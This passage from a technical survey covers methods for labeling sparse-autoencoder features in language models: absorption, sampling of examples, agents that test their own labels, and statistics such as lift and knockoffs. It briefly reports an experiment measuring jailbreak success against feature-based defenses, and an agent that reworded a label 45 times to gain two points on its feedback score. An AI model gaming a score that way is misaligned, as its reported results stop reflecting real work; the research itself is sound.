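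In an example from *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026), a feature fires on seven of ten cases of its concept and other features cover the remaining three, so its sensitivity is 70% and its absorption score is 30%. Finding those three cases requires a separate way to identify the concept. For this, Chanin and colleagues used a linear classifier trained on the model's activations. They counted a case only if a single other feature clearly carried the missing information.

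They found absorption in every dictionary they tested, including hundreds of public ones. It was more common in larger and sparser dictionaries. Their measure probably understates absorption, because it misses cases in which absorption is split among several features or the general feature still fires weakly. It also doesn't work beyond layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because by then the model has moved the first-letter information to another token. They tested only first letters, so it is less certain how often absorption affects concepts such as deception or medical advice.

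Feature splitting is a related problem in which a larger dictionary divides one concept among several features. For example, one Gemma Scope dictionary has separate features for tokens starting with "l" and with "L". Splitting is less troublesome than absorption as long as each label is as specific as its feature. The label "starts with L" would be too broad for either feature, but the top examples show the difference in capitalization.

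Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove in *C2R* that both the standard penalty and TopK favor absorption in a two-feature model, because each operates on one token at a time. They add a penalty, computed over a whole batch, for features with similar directions that share a concept between them. They report less splitting and absorption with no loss of reconstruction accuracy. The mathematical guarantee depends on a condition that held for 88.1% of the 4,555 absorption pairs they checked. Existing dictionaries would have to be retrained for their labels to benefit.

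### Do dictionaries remove the problem?

Papers that use dictionaries sometimes treat polysemanticity as solved. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) states that sparse autoencoders "undo this polysemanticity" and calls the resulting features highly monosemantic (having a single meaning). *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (2026) more cautiously states that features are not guaranteed to have a single meaning, but that dictionaries come remarkably close compared with other methods that need no labeled data.

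The careful version fits the evidence better. Bricken's and Cunningham's groups found dictionary features easier to label than neurons, and PRISM's five labels were most alike for Gemma Scope features. But the PRISM result is weaker support than it seems, because five similar labels can all be wrong, and these scored close to chance.

Some mixing is also expected in theory, because training rewards accurate reconstruction with few active features and does not require each feature to have one meaning. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) describes dictionaries that are optimal by those two standards as "routinely polysemantic". In its toy model, the optimal amount of mixing depends on how often the underlying concepts occur together. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) also notes that sparsity encourages one feature to combine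 concepts that often co-occur. Chanin and colleagues cite a case in which a second autoencoder, trained on the directions learned by the first, broke an "Einstein" feature into parts that included "German", "Physicist" and "starts with E".

Averages over a whole dictionary can hide problems with the features that matter most. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) measured each feature's dominance, its average share of the total activation on an input, in hundreds of dictionaries. The most dominant features were systematically harder to interpret and more likely to duplicate one another. In the median dictionary, the ten features that fired most often supplied 7.8% of the activation on an input, and in some dictionaries they supplied over 30%. A random sample of features would rarely include any of these ten, so it could make a dictionary seem more interpretable and less redundant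 than it is in use.

A feature whose label fits its strong firings can still fire weakly on other things. For instance, most of the weakest firings of Bricken and colleagues' Arabic feature were not on Arabic script. Such firings may come from interference rather than a second concept. When directions overlap, one concept can produce a small value on another's feature, as the colors did in the three-arrow example. This interference may have little effect on the model. To distinguish it from a real second meaning, researchers would need to group the weak firings by cause, or delete them and measure the effect.

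A more cautious label would state the range it applies to. In the mixture example, "A, when the value is above 6" has a precision of about 98%, but it covers only half of A's firings and about 5% of all the unit's firings.

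## Does showing the explainer a different sample of examples help?

An explainer that sees only a unit's 20 strongest activations has no evidence about the weaker ones. Researchers can give it examples from the whole range of activation strengths, limit how many contain the same token, or add texts on which the unit doesn't activate. Some of these changes improve labels, but a sample that corrects one distortion can make another worse.

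### Sampling across the range

The simplest alternative to the top 20 is a random sample of 20 firings. Quantile sampling makes the sample more even by sorting the firings by value, dividing them into ten equal groups and taking two from each. Another option is to select firings in proportion to their value, so a firing at 6 is twice as likely to appear as one at 3.

Two invented units from earlier sections show how these methods differ. The first fires 1,000 times on concept A, with an average value of 6, and 9,000 times on concept B, with an average of 3. The second responds more strongly to "harbor" than to "that", but "that" is 1,000 times as common. Suppose the second unit counts as firing whenever its value is above 2.

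| Method | Examples of A, out of 20 | Examples of "harbor", out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest firings | 20 | 2 |
| Random | 2 | 0.3 |
| Quantiles | 2 | 0.3 |
| In proportion to value | 3.6 | 0.3 |

All three alternatives reveal concept B, which the top 20 hid. Random and quantile sampling give the same mix on average, but the mix varies less between quantile samples. About 12% of random samples would contain no example of A, compared with 2% of quantile samples, because quantile sampling always draws from the top group, where most of A's firings are. Using ten intervals of equal width instead of ten groups of equal size would overrepresent very strong firings, which are few, and A would supply about eight of the 20 examples.

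None of these methods helps with "harbor". "That" accounts for about 99% of the second unit's firings, so three quarters of random samples would not include "harbor". Sampling across the range therefore reduces the bias towards a unit's strongest concept but can increase the bias towards common tokens. It should also reduce the share of unrelated rare tokens in the sample, since these may reach the top of the list but account for few firings.

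### Limiting tokens and mixing corpora

One way to reduce the influence of common tokens is to allow each token only, say, two of the 20 places. "That" would then fill two places instead of 18. But a cap would mislead the explainer about a feature that detects a single word. For a feature that fires on "forever", 18 of the 20 examples would have to be weak firings on other words, and the explainer might well write a broader label. A cap also doesn't correct the drift of rare words, because the misleading examples in that case involve many different tokens.

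Using several corpora addresses the problem that Bolukbasi and colleagues found in BERT. One corpus can dominate a pooled list, so it is safer to take an equal number of examples from each corpus, or to label the feature separately for each corpus and compare the labels. Neither method removes the distortions within each corpus.

The corpus also determines which features have examples. Paulo and colleagues ran 10 million tokens of RedPajama, a large web-based collection, through a dictionary of 131,000 features for Gemma 2 9B. On average, 15% of a layer's features never fired, compared with 1% for the Pile, which is closer to the dictionary's training data. Median detection scores were similar, at 0.74 for RedPajama and 0.76 for the Pile, but this doesn't show that a feature would get the same label from both.

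### Contrasting texts with the same token

For the feature that fires on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't", every example shows a marked "stop", so an explainer may label the feature "the word 'stop'". Passages such as "the next bus stop", where the feature stays at zero, rule out that label. Researchers can find such passages by searching the corpus for places where the tokens that activate the feature appear without activating it.

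Random non-firing texts are a poor substitute because they rarely contain the token in question. If "stop" makes up 0.01% of tokens, only about one in 300 random 32-token passages contains it, and nearly three quarters of 100-passage samples would not contain it at all. Paulo and colleagues also note that you can't tell from random non-firing texts whether a feature responds to a token everywhere or only in a certain context.

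Researchers can also remove the context. EleutherAI took GPT-2 features that responded to only a few different tokens and put each of those tokens among 19 random ones. A feature that still fires doesn't need the context, so a label that names only the token is probably right. Early layers contained a substantial share of these features.

Same-token contrasts fix labels that omit the context and are therefore too broad. They can't reveal concept B in the mixture example, because the search starts from tokens already among the examples.

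### A comparison on real features

Paulo and colleagues compared labels from top, random and quantile samples on more than 500 features of the same Gemma 2 9B dictionary. They scored the labels by fuzzing, detection and an embedding test, in which a small model turns the label and the passages into vectors and ranks the passages by similarity to the label. The embedding score is the probability that a passage that activates the feature ranks above one that doesn't. Chance is about 0.5 on all three tests. The table gives medians, with the range of the middle half of features in brackets.

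| Test | Top examples | Random sample | Quantile sample | Random label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing | 0.73 (0.64–0.83) | 0.76 (0.68–0.86) | 0.77 (0.69–0.87) | 0.51 (0.45–0.57) |
| Detection | 0.72 (0.62–0.82) | 0.74 (0.62–0.84) | 0.74 (0.64–0.85) | 0.51 (0.45–0.58) |
| Embedding | 0.70 (0.58–0.80) | 0.66 (0.56–0.78) | 0.68 (0.57–0.80) | 0.51 (0.44–0.57) |

Broad sampling raised the median fuzzing score by 0.03–0.04 and the median detection score by 0.02, but top examples did best on the embedding test. With 500 features, each median has a standard error of roughly 0.01, so the fuzzing gain is unlikely to be due to chance, but the differences of 0.02 could be. All these differences are small compared with the variation between features.

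The number of examples mattered about as much as the sampling method.

| Test | 10 examples | 20 examples | 40 examples | 60 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing | 0.73 (0.62–0.85) | 0.74 (0.64–0.85) | 0.76 (0.67–0.86) | 0.75 (0.66–0.85) |
| Detection | 0.71 (0.58–0.82) | 0.72 (0.60–0.84) | 0.74 (0.63–0.85) | 0.73 (0.62–0.84) |
| Embedding | 0.64 (0.54–0.74) | 0.66 (0.54–0.76) | 0.68 (0.57–0.80) | 0.68 (0.57–0.79) |

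The scores stopped improving after 40 examples, at least with Llama 3.1 70B as the explainer.

Scores for individual features changed a lot in both directions, which the medians don't show. For one feature, the explainer's label from the top examples was about buffers, things that separate or protect, and had a detection score of 0.74. Its label from a random sample scored 0.93 and also covered "buff" and "Buffy", which suggests that the feature responds partly to spelling. For another feature, the label from the top examples was about food, often leftovers, and scored 0.89. The label from the random sample was vague, describing tokens near prepositions, articles and words for possession or quantity, and scored 0.54.

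### Did the test favor broad samples?

The test passages came from the same activation range as the broad samples. For each feature, Paulo and colleagues used 100 activating passages, ten from each tenth of the activation distribution, and 100 non-activating ones. Labels from quantile samples were therefore tested on the kind of passages the explainer had seen, while labels from top samples were tested mostly on weaker activations. In 2024, after a similar result on GPT-2, EleutherAI had remarked that scores should rise if the explainer's examples and the test passages came from the same range.

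The mixture example shows how much the choice of test passages can matter. Suppose a perfect scorer uses either the label "A" or the label "B" to classify 100 activating passages and 100 others that contain neither concept. If the activating passages come from the whole range, the scorer classifies 55% of the 200 passages correctly with "A" and 95% with "B". If they come only from the strongest tenth, it classifies 91% correctly with "A" and 59% with "B".

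Paulo and colleagues acknowledge that the advantage of broad sampling would disappear in a test on only the strongest firings. They broke the results down by activation strength. Labels from top examples were better at rejecting non-activating passages but missed more of the weak firings. Labels from broad samples also did worse on weak firings than on strong ones, but the drop was smaller.

Testing over the whole range is still appropriate for a label meant to cover all of a unit's firings. But the small gains suggest that hidden concepts as extreme as B are uncommon in this dictionary, or that vaguer labels cancel out much of the benefit of finding them.

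### Revising a label with counterexamples

Researchers can also look for evidence against a label without changing the examples that produced it. *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* (Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi, 2025) does this with "close negatives", sentences that resemble the activating ones but don't activate the feature. For the "stop" feature, "the bus will stop here" is a close negative. It disproves the label "the word 'stop'" because it contains the word but doesn't activate the feature. A sentence about tax law can't disprove that label if it doesn't contain the word.

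They combine these sentences with two changes to the explainer. A label consists of separate components rather than one phrase, so it can describe a feature with several meanings. The explainer also revises its label repeatedly, using a branching search to pursue more than one possible revision. Both changes improved the labels, and testing with close negatives exposed biases in existing methods. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* likewise calls for attempts at falsification before linking a high-level behavior to a single feature.

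Close negatives make a label narrower, but they can't show that it should be broader. That requires examples where the feature fires but the label doesn't apply.

### Agents that write their own tests

A language model can also write new texts to test a label. In *SAEExplainer* (2026), Neuronpedia's label for one feature described web development instructions, but texts based on that label did not activate the feature at all. Texts based on a new label about the programming language Dart activated it strongly. Another feature was labeled "third-person singular verbs" but responded to "Hates" in film titles. Both cases were selected to illustrate the method's strengths, so they don't show how common such errors are.

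Han, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *SAGE*, run this kind of test in a loop. GPT-5 reads a feature's top ten examples and proposes four labels. It then writes a text that should activate the feature if a label is right, measures the activation, and accepts, rejects or revises the label. One feature's Neuronpedia label covered all English contractions with "n't", but "won't" and "don't" didn't activate it, so the new label was limited to "can't". Another feature fired on locks in program code, but not on "He turned the lock on the door."

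Han and colleagues compared new labels with Neuronpedia's for ten features in each of four layers of three models. They asked a language model to write sentences from each label, and counted a sentence as a success if it activated the feature to at least half of the highest value in the top ten examples. Averaged over the 12 layers, 59% of sentences succeeded with the new labels and 30% with Neuronpedia's. The average simulation score on separate strong, medium and weak examples rose less, from 0.64 to 0.71. The sentence test resembles the loop that produced the new labels and doesn't count activations below the halfway mark, so it favors labels that describe strong activations.

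In *From Input to Output*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) also test whether a label is too broad. Their agent, DAFI, writes some texts that should activate the feature and some near misses that should not, an idea they credit to Ma and colleagues. The score is the harmonic mean of the success rates on the two kinds of text. On 100 Gemma Scope features, DAFI scored 91.4% and SAGE 78.3%. DAFI has an advantage because it uses this score to guide its revisions. Its first drafts, written from Neuronpedia's examples, already scored 82.1%, so the revisions added 9.3 points.

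DAFI can also work without a corpus. It inserts every token in the vocabulary into a short template, such as "The" followed by the token, and records which ones activate the feature. Each token appears once per template, so common tokens have no more chances than rare ones to reach an extreme value. Labels that started from this evidence reached 88.5% after revision. In at least one case, this found activating tokens that were missing from the corpus examples. But a short template provides little context, and the full vocabulary includes under-trained tokens, whose unusual embeddings could produce misleading activations.

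*Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) tests each label on 12 texts that should activate the feature and 12 matched controls, and compares an initial label with up to four revisions on seven measures. A revised label ranked first for 64% of features with GPT-4o mini, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet. These figures are weaker evidence for revision than they appear, because if all five labels were equally good, one of the four revisions would rank first 80% of the time.

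Agents don't always produce better labels than a single reading of examples. Parkhamchuk and Payne built an agent that samples the whole activation range and tries to disprove its own labels with contrasting pairs and edge cases. On 27 Gemma 2 2B features, it averaged 81.6% across detection, fuzzing and embedding tests, while Delphi, EleutherAI's standard labeling software, averaged 83.8%. The agent and Delphi each had the best label for 13 features.

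The agent used these scores as feedback, and its labels became more like Delphi's. In one run, it tried 45 rewordings in a row to gain two percentage points, without investigating the feature further. The tests may partly explain why these results conflict with those for SAGE and DAFI. Random non-firing passages rarely mention door locks, so the usual detection test would hardly penalize a label that wrongly included them.

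An agent's starting examples limit what it can discover. In the mixture example, an agent that saw only the top ten would propose "A", find that texts about A activate the unit and near misses don't, and accept the label without encountering B. Maher, Schrader and Ayonrinde (2026), in *Multi-shot AutoInterp*, suggest that some features seem impossible to explain because earlier studies didn't let the explainer experiment. That may be true, but an agent that can experiment still needs some reason to test the right concept.

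Agents are also expensive. Parkhamchuk and Payne's agents cost $0.39–1.70 per feature, about 2,000 to 8,500 times what Paulo and colleagues estimate for a single reading. This makes agents more practical for a few important features than for a whole dictionary.

### Are weak firings good evidence?

One argument for using top activations is that weak firings may be noise. EleutherAI found that labels fit weak firings less well, especially in smaller dictionaries, and suggested that such firings are less related to the "true" feature. The weak firings of Bricken and colleagues' Arabic-script feature fit this pattern. Even labels from broad samples did worse on weak firings, which also suggests that many of these firings have no simple description. But labels based on top examples could also score worse on weak firings because the feature responds to a second concept, such as B, so low scores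 alone don't prove that weak firings are noise.

Broad samples can also confuse the explainer, as they did for the food feature. Paulo and colleagues gave the explainer the strength of each firing, which would have let it discount weak examples, but this raised median fuzzing and detection scores by only 0.01.

Parkhamchuk and Payne give the main argument for showing the explainer weaker examples too. In their features, the strongest examples often looked clean, but the weaker activations, more than 98% of the total, looked different and much noisier. They asked interpretability experts to write labels that covered the full range, but these labels averaged 58% on detection, compared with 85% for Delphi's. For example, an expert described one feature as firing on "so" or "thus" in "so far" and "thus far", and on "to" in "to date". This label scored 59%, while Delphi's "The phrase 'so far'"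 scored 97.5%.

They conclude that the scorer applies detailed labels poorly. This is plausible here because the expert's label also covers "so far" and should identify nearly all the same passages. But the simple label's high score suggests that the extra phrases account for few of the feature's firings. Describing weak firings completely can therefore make a label harder to use without explaining much more of what the feature does.

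Another argument for top activations is that strong firings affect the model more. A firing at 6 adds twice as much to the reconstruction as one at 3. But weak firings can make up for this if there are enough of them. In the mixture example, B supplies most of the total activation, and still supplies 71% if the values are squared to give strong firings more weight. To test the argument on a real feature, researchers could delete its strong and weak firings separately and compare the effects on the model's output.

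The firings a label needs to describe also depend on how the label will be used. In the mixture example, if a monitoring system raises an alarm only when the unit's value exceeds 6, nearly all its alarms will be for A, so a label from the top examples is adequate. But if someone deletes the unit to remove A from the model's processing, most of the firings they delete will be on B, which that label doesn't mention.

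## Which statistics separate a concept from a frequent token?

Random and quantile samples mostly left out "harbor" because "that" occurred 1,000 times as often. Comparing a token's share of a unit's firings with its share of the corpus can correct for this. If its share of the firings is far larger, the token's frequency alone can't explain why the unit fires on it.

### Lift

The lift of a token *t* is its share of the unit's firings divided by its share of the corpus:

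$$\mathrm{lift}(t)=\frac{p(t\mid \text{fires})}{p(t)}=\frac{p(\text{fires}\mid t)}{p(\text{fires})} .$$

The two fractions are equal by Bayes' rule, so a lift of 4 also means the unit is four times as likely to fire on this token as on an average one. The base-2 logarithm of lift is called pointwise mutual information. It is zero if the token and the firings are unrelated, and it rises by one each time the lift doubles. A count-weighted version, *p*(*t* | fires) log₂ lift(*t*), multiplies the logarithm by the token's share of the firings.

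Suppose a unit fires on 100 tokens in a corpus of a million. Of these, 31 are in the table and the rest are spread over other tokens.

| Token | Occurrences | Firings | Lift | log₂ lift | Weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "the" | 50,000 | 20 | 4 | 2.0 | 0.40 |
| "mortgage" | 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 10.0 | 1.00 |
| A token that occurs once | 1 | 1 | 10,000 | 13.3 | 0.13 |

A plain count of firings puts "the" first, and lift puts the one-off token first. Only the weighted version puts "mortgage" first.

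Lift fails here because a token gets the maximum score, which is 1/*p*(fires) or 10,000 for this unit, whenever the unit fires on all its occurrences. A token that occurs once needs only one firing. If the corpus contains 5,000 such tokens, even a unit that fires on 100 tokens at random has a 39% chance of firing on at least one of them. A common normalized version, which divides log₂ lift by −log₂ *p*(*t*, fires), still gives the one-off token a higher score (0.67) than "mortgage" (0.60).

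The same calculation works for words near the firing token. In the earlier example, "the" appears in about 81% of all 32-token windows, so its lift is about 1 if it appears in 16 of a unit's 20 top windows. "Harbor" appears in about one window in 3,000, so its lift is over 400 if it appears in three of the 20.

### Pseudo-counts

Smoothing is another way to stop single firings from dominating. Let *k* be the number of firings on a token and *e* the number expected if the unit fired at random, which is 5 for "the", 0.01 for "mortgage" and 0.0001 for the one-off token. The unsmoothed lift is *k*/*e*. A smoothed version adds a pseudo-count *m* to both:

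$$\frac{k+m}{e+m} .$$

With *m* = 1, "mortgage" scores 10.9, "the" 3.5 and the one-off token 2.0. The pseudo-count adds *m* to both the observed and expected firings, which pulls the lift towards 1 unless the counts are large enough to outweigh it. In this example, any *m* above about 0.001 puts "mortgage" ahead of the one-off token.

A large pseudo-count also penalizes rare words that do activate the unit. If a token occurs three times and the unit fires every time, chance is a very unlikely explanation, but with *m* = 1 the token scores only 4.0, barely more than "the". With *m* = 0.1 it scores 31. The weighted version doesn't separate the token from "the", giving both 0.40.

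*Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* applies similar smoothing to whole texts. It takes the share of step-by-step reasoning texts in which a feature is active and the share of ordinary web texts in which it is active, adds 0.01 to each, and divides the first by the second. A feature active in 0.5% of the reasoning texts and none of the web texts then has a ratio of 1.5 instead of an infinite one.

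### Why average activation favors rare tokens

Ranking tokens by their highest activation favors common tokens, which have more chances to reach an extreme value. Ranking them by average activation favors rare tokens instead, because their averages vary more. If single activations have a standard deviation of 1, an average over *n* occurrences has a standard deviation of 1/√*n*, so rare tokens fill both ends of the ranking.

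In the earlier example, "harbor" occurs 100 times with an average of 1.5. Suppose the corpus also contains 1,000 unrelated tokens that occur once each and have a true average of 0. About 67 of them will exceed 1.5 by chance, and the highest will typically be about 3.2. If each occurred five times instead, the expected number of tokens with an average above 1.5 would be only 0.4.

The reasoning-feature study ranks tokens by average activation and requires at least five occurrences of each. It requires only three occurrences for two-token sequences and two for three-token sequences, so chance has more influence on those rankings. Pseudo-counts are an alternative to a cutoff. Adding five imaginary occurrences with an activation of 0 to every token lowers the average for "harbor" from 1.5 to 1.43, but the average for a token seen once falls from 3.2 to about 0.5.

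### Choosing words by mutual information

All these statistics require counting a feature's firings, but Wu and colleagues developed a method that doesn't. To counter the frequency bias in top examples discussed earlier, they describe each feature with *M* words from a fixed vocabulary. Each word appears in the vocabulary only once, so "again" can't fill five places in the description as it did among the top examples.

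They choose the set of words *V′* that has the most mutual information with *C*, the knowledge encoded in the feature's direction:

$$I(V';C)=H(C)-H(C\mid V') .$$

*H* is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. *H*(*C*) is the same for every choice of words, so the best set leaves the least uncertainty about *C*. A word that fits many features equally well does little to reduce that uncertainty.

The probabilities come from comparing the feature's direction with the model's output embeddings. The words therefore describe what the direction resembles at the model's output, which can differ from what makes the feature fire. For example, the feature that promotes the token "8" fires before that token appears. The published formula maximizes a sum of terms that are never positive, which could favor words with almost no connection to the feature, because their terms are close to zero. The words in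 the published examples mostly make sense, so the implementation may differ from the formula.

Wu and colleagues compared their method with two others on features of Mistral 7B. One of those two uses the five text spans that most activate a feature, and the other, N2G, trims such spans to the essential tokens. Wu and colleagues had a GPT-4o model summarize each set of words or spans, then used a separate query to rate how well the summary matched the set. They used a four-level scale and counted the top two levels as success.

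| Method | Features that fired in the validation texts | All features |
|---|---|---|
| Top spans | 59.2% | 23.2% |
| N2G | 38.8% | 15.1% |
| Mutual information | 67.4% | 67.0% |

The gap in the last column comes mostly from coverage. Judging by the two percentages for top spans, only about 39% of the features fired in the validation texts, and both methods that need examples were marked as failing on the other 61%. The fairer comparison is 67.4% against 59.2%.

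Even that comparison is weak evidence that the labels are true, because the judge assessed whether the words matched the summary, not whether the feature responded to the concept. The table also implies that the mutual-information method succeeded about 67% of the time both for features that never fired in the validation texts and for those that did. Ten words close to any direction in the embedding space may often suggest a theme, much as random directions in BERT had coherent top-ten lists.

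Wu and colleagues also tested whether the labels were useful. They had a language model pick features with safety-related labels, amplified those features, and measured how often jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) succeeded. The success rate was 81.6% without a defense, 83.0% when the labels came from top spans, 80.6% with N2G and 73.2% with mutual information. This is better evidence for the mutual information method, because its labels led to a different choice of features and a better result. But reminding the model in the prompt to respond responsibly reduced the rate to 73.0% and harmed general helpfulness less.

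### How much does the token alone explain?

Even when "mortgage" has the highest weighted lift, the unit may respond to it only in certain contexts. Three measures describe how far a unit is just a token detector:

- The *top-30 share* is the share of the unit's total activation that falls on its 30 most activating tokens.
- *Token entropy* is −Σ *a*ₜ log₂ *a*ₜ, where *a*ₜ is token *t*'s share of the total activation. It is 0 if all the activation is on one token, and log₂ *n* if it is spread equally over *n* tokens.
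- *Variance explained by token identity* is

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}\big(E[f\mid \text{token}]\big)}{\mathrm{Var}(f)} ,$$

where *f* is the unit's value. To compute it, replace each value with the average for that token and see how much of the variance remains.

Four invented units show how these measures differ. Each outputs 1 when it fires and 0 otherwise. The 1,000 legal terms are equally common and together make up 1% of the corpus.

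| The unit fires on | Top-30 share | Token entropy | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every "forever" | 100% | 0 bits | 100% |
| 2% of occurrences of "the" | 100% | 0 bits | 1.9% |
| Every occurrence of 1,000 legal terms | 3% | 10 bits | 100% |
| 10% of occurrences of those terms | 3% | 10 bits | 9.9% |

The top-30 share and token entropy can't distinguish the "forever" unit from the one that fires on "the" in a few contexts. The variance measure can, because "the" by itself hardly predicts whether the unit fires. But it gives 100% to the unit for legal terms, which is a token detector with a long list of tokens. A label such as "legal terms" would suit that unit, but "legal discussions" would wrongly imply that context matters.

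Rare tokens also bias the variance measure. If a token occurs only once, its average equals its one value, so the token seems to explain that value perfectly. For a unit whose values are pure noise, the measure's expected value is about the number of distinct tokens divided by the total number of tokens in the corpus. That is 5% for 50,000 distinct tokens in a corpus of a million, but 30% for 3,000 in a corpus of 10,000. Researchers can avoid the bias by calculating the averages on one half of the corpus and testing them on the other.

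*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) used a simpler form of the variance measure with two groups, tokens that fit a description and tokens that don't. It ran several hundred such tests on neurons that had close counterparts in GPT-2 models trained from different random starts. The most common type of neuron fired on one word or part of a word, and these neurons were mostly in the first two layers.

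In that study, a common word such as "on" often has four tokens, depending on capitalization and whether a space comes before it. A unit that responded equally to all four would have an entropy of 2 bits despite detecting a single word, so it makes sense to merge such variants before computing any of the three measures. The study also found neurons that respond to the previous token, such as a comma, whatever the current token is. It found them by shifting its labels by one position, and all three measures would miss them if based only on the current token.

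The reasoning-feature study reports the top-30 share for real dictionary features, using the 100 features in each of seven model layers whose activations were most elevated on step-by-step reasoning. The average share was 0.40–0.57 for reasoning on difficult mathematics problems and 0.62–0.71 for reasoning on questions from a wide range of subjects. The share therefore depends on the texts, although the selected features also differed largely between the two sets of problems.

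A high share doesn't reliably identify features that the tokens alone can activate. In all seven layers, the share was higher for the general questions than for the mathematics problems. But in five of those layers, fewer of the general-question features than the mathematics features responded when the team inserted their most activating tokens into ordinary text. This may be because some features need both a particular token and a particular context, such as "the" in mathematical prose.

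### Giving each token its own vector

Dooms and Wilhelm's tokenized autoencoder uses the table of token vectors described earlier to separate out the token's contribution during training, rather than measuring it afterward.

Each token's vector starts as the activation that the model produces for that token without any context. Training then adjusts the vector with a learning rate up to 100 times higher than for the rest of the autoencoder, because the vector changes only when its token appears. The encoder doesn't use these vectors, so a feature can still respond to a token alone. Such a feature improves the reconstruction less, though, because the token's vector already supplies much of what the feature would add.

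In layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, tokenized dictionaries matched the accuracy of standard ones with about 25% fewer active features. Across GPT-2's later layers, they reached the standard dictionaries' final accuracy 6–10 times faster. The advantage also held in a larger model, Pythia 1.4B, although the dictionaries trained on it were undertrained. Replacing that model's activations with a standard dictionary's reconstruction raised prediction loss by 7.6% in layer 12 and 15.5% in layer 20, compared with 4.5% and 12.1% for the tokenized version.

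It is less clear how much the features themselves improve. Dooms and Wilhelm made the hand ratings mentioned earlier without knowing which dictionary each feature came from. Token vectors raised the consistency of TopK features from 3.4 to 4.2 out of 5, and also raised their complexity, to 3.0. But the gain was small over an existing public dictionary without token vectors, which scored 4.1 for consistency and 2.5 for complexity.

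Dooms and Wilhelm also sorted the first 25 features of a tokenized dictionary into tentative categories. Many responded to pairs or short sequences of tokens, such as "shown that" and "found that", and only one, for movie plots, had an overall theme. Removing the influence of single tokens seems to leave plenty of local wording for the features to learn. They suggest extending the table to longer sequences.

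If the table represents "forever", the dictionary may have no feature for that word even though the model represents it, so a missing feature doesn't show that the model lacks the representation. The method also requires training a new dictionary, so it can't correct labels for existing ones.

### Testing many tokens and features at once

A researcher who checks enough tokens will find some that seem related to any unit. A Bonferroni correction accounts for this by dividing the usual 5% threshold by the number of tests, which gives a threshold of one in a million for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. If the unit in the first table fired at random, the chance of its firing on that particular one-off token would be one in 10,000, so the token passes the usual threshold but fails the corrected one. "Mortgage" passes the corrected threshold, at about one in 10²⁷, and so does "the", at about one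 in ten million.

A statistically significant result for "the" means only that chance is a poor explanation. The unit may fire on phrases such as "the mortgage" rather than on "the" alone. The calculation also assumes that firings are independent. If all ten "mortgage" firings came from one web page, they would be closer to a single observation, so counting documents is safer than counting tokens.

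Knauer, Beinrucker and Rodner (2026), in *ConceptTracer*, measured the mutual information between neurons and medical diagnoses in TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data. Its 4,608 neurons and the 660 diagnosis categories gave about 3 million pairs, so an uncorrected 5% threshold could produce about 150,000 false findings. To correct for this, they repeatedly shuffled the diagnoses among patients and compared each real score with the highest scores from the shuffled data. Fewer than 1% of neurons passed. A similar test on text would need to shuffle whole documents, because neighboring tokens are related.

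These corrections make even one false finding unlikely, which can be too strict in a search for hundreds of features. A less strict goal is to limit the false discovery rate, the expected share of false findings among those selected. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, did this with knockoffs, artificial copies of the features that serve as controls:

1. For each feature, generate a knockoff that has the same correlations with the other features, without using the property of interest.
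2. Train a classifier to predict the property from the features and their knockoffs together.
3. Subtract the size of the knockoff's weight in the classifier from the size of the feature's own weight. Call the difference *W*.
4. Select the features for which *W* is at least τ, the smallest threshold that meets the condition

$$\frac{1+\#\{j:W_j\le-\tau\}}{\#\{j:W_j\ge\tau\}}\le q .$$

The method works because a feature that adds no information about the property is as likely to score below its knockoff as above it, so the number of features with *W* below −τ estimates how many irrelevant features have *W* above τ.

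Enkhbayar applied this test to a dictionary for Pythia-70M, using 4,096 movie-review sentences labeled positive or negative. The test covered the 512 features with the highest average activation, out of 32,768. With *q* = 0.1, it selected 129 features at a threshold of 0.158. To meet the condition, at most 11 features can have had a *W* of −0.158 or lower.

The guarantee requires that swapping any feature with its knockoff leaves the joint distribution unchanged. Enkhbayar generated the knockoffs from a normal distribution fitted to the features' covariances. Dictionary features are never negative and are often exactly zero, so they don't follow a normal distribution, and the 10% limit is only approximate. The paper suggests that researchers could report that at most 10% of the 129 are false, but the limit applies to the average over repeated use of the method, and the share in any one selection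 can be higher. The experiment used a single random seed, so it doesn't show how much the selection would change with new knockoffs.

Enkhbayar concludes that about 25% of the features encode sentiment and the other 75% are noise or spurious correlations, but failing the test doesn't show that a feature is either of those. The test may have missed weak effects, and a relevant feature can fail if another one carries the same information. A feature for Arabic script would also fail, because it has nothing to do with movie reviews. The paper describes features with strongly negative *W* as misleading, but some negative values should occur by chance, and the method uses them to estimate the errors.

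Researchers use knockoffs to test whether a feature is associated with a property they have already chosen, such as positive sentiment. This association isn't enough to label the feature, which might respond to sentiment or just to the word "wonderful". This test also considered only the most active 1.6% of the dictionary, so it provides little evidence about rare features.

### When a word and a concept always occur together

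Suppose every text about home loans in a corpus contains the word "mortgage", the word appears nowhere else, and a unit fires on it every time. The labels "the word 'mortgage'" and "home loans" then fit the data equally well. Lift, entropy and knockoffs can't separate the two labels, because they all use the same record of tokens and activations. A larger corpus helps only if it includes texts about home loans that lack the word, or texts on other subjects that contain it.

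Researchers can test whether a unit responds to a word or its topic by writing text that contains only one of them, such as a passage about borrowing to buy a house that avoids the word "mortgage", or a list of unrelated words that includes it. But if the word and topic always appeared together in the model's training data, training did little to favor representing them separately, and there may be no answer to which one the unit represents.

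Conversely, the model may represent the word and the concept separately while the dictionary captures only the word. The reasoning-feature study gives a mathematical argument for this, using the example of "wait", a word that often appears when a model reconsiders a step. The argument assumes that the word has one fixed direction, while the reasoning varies from text to text and is spread over many directions.

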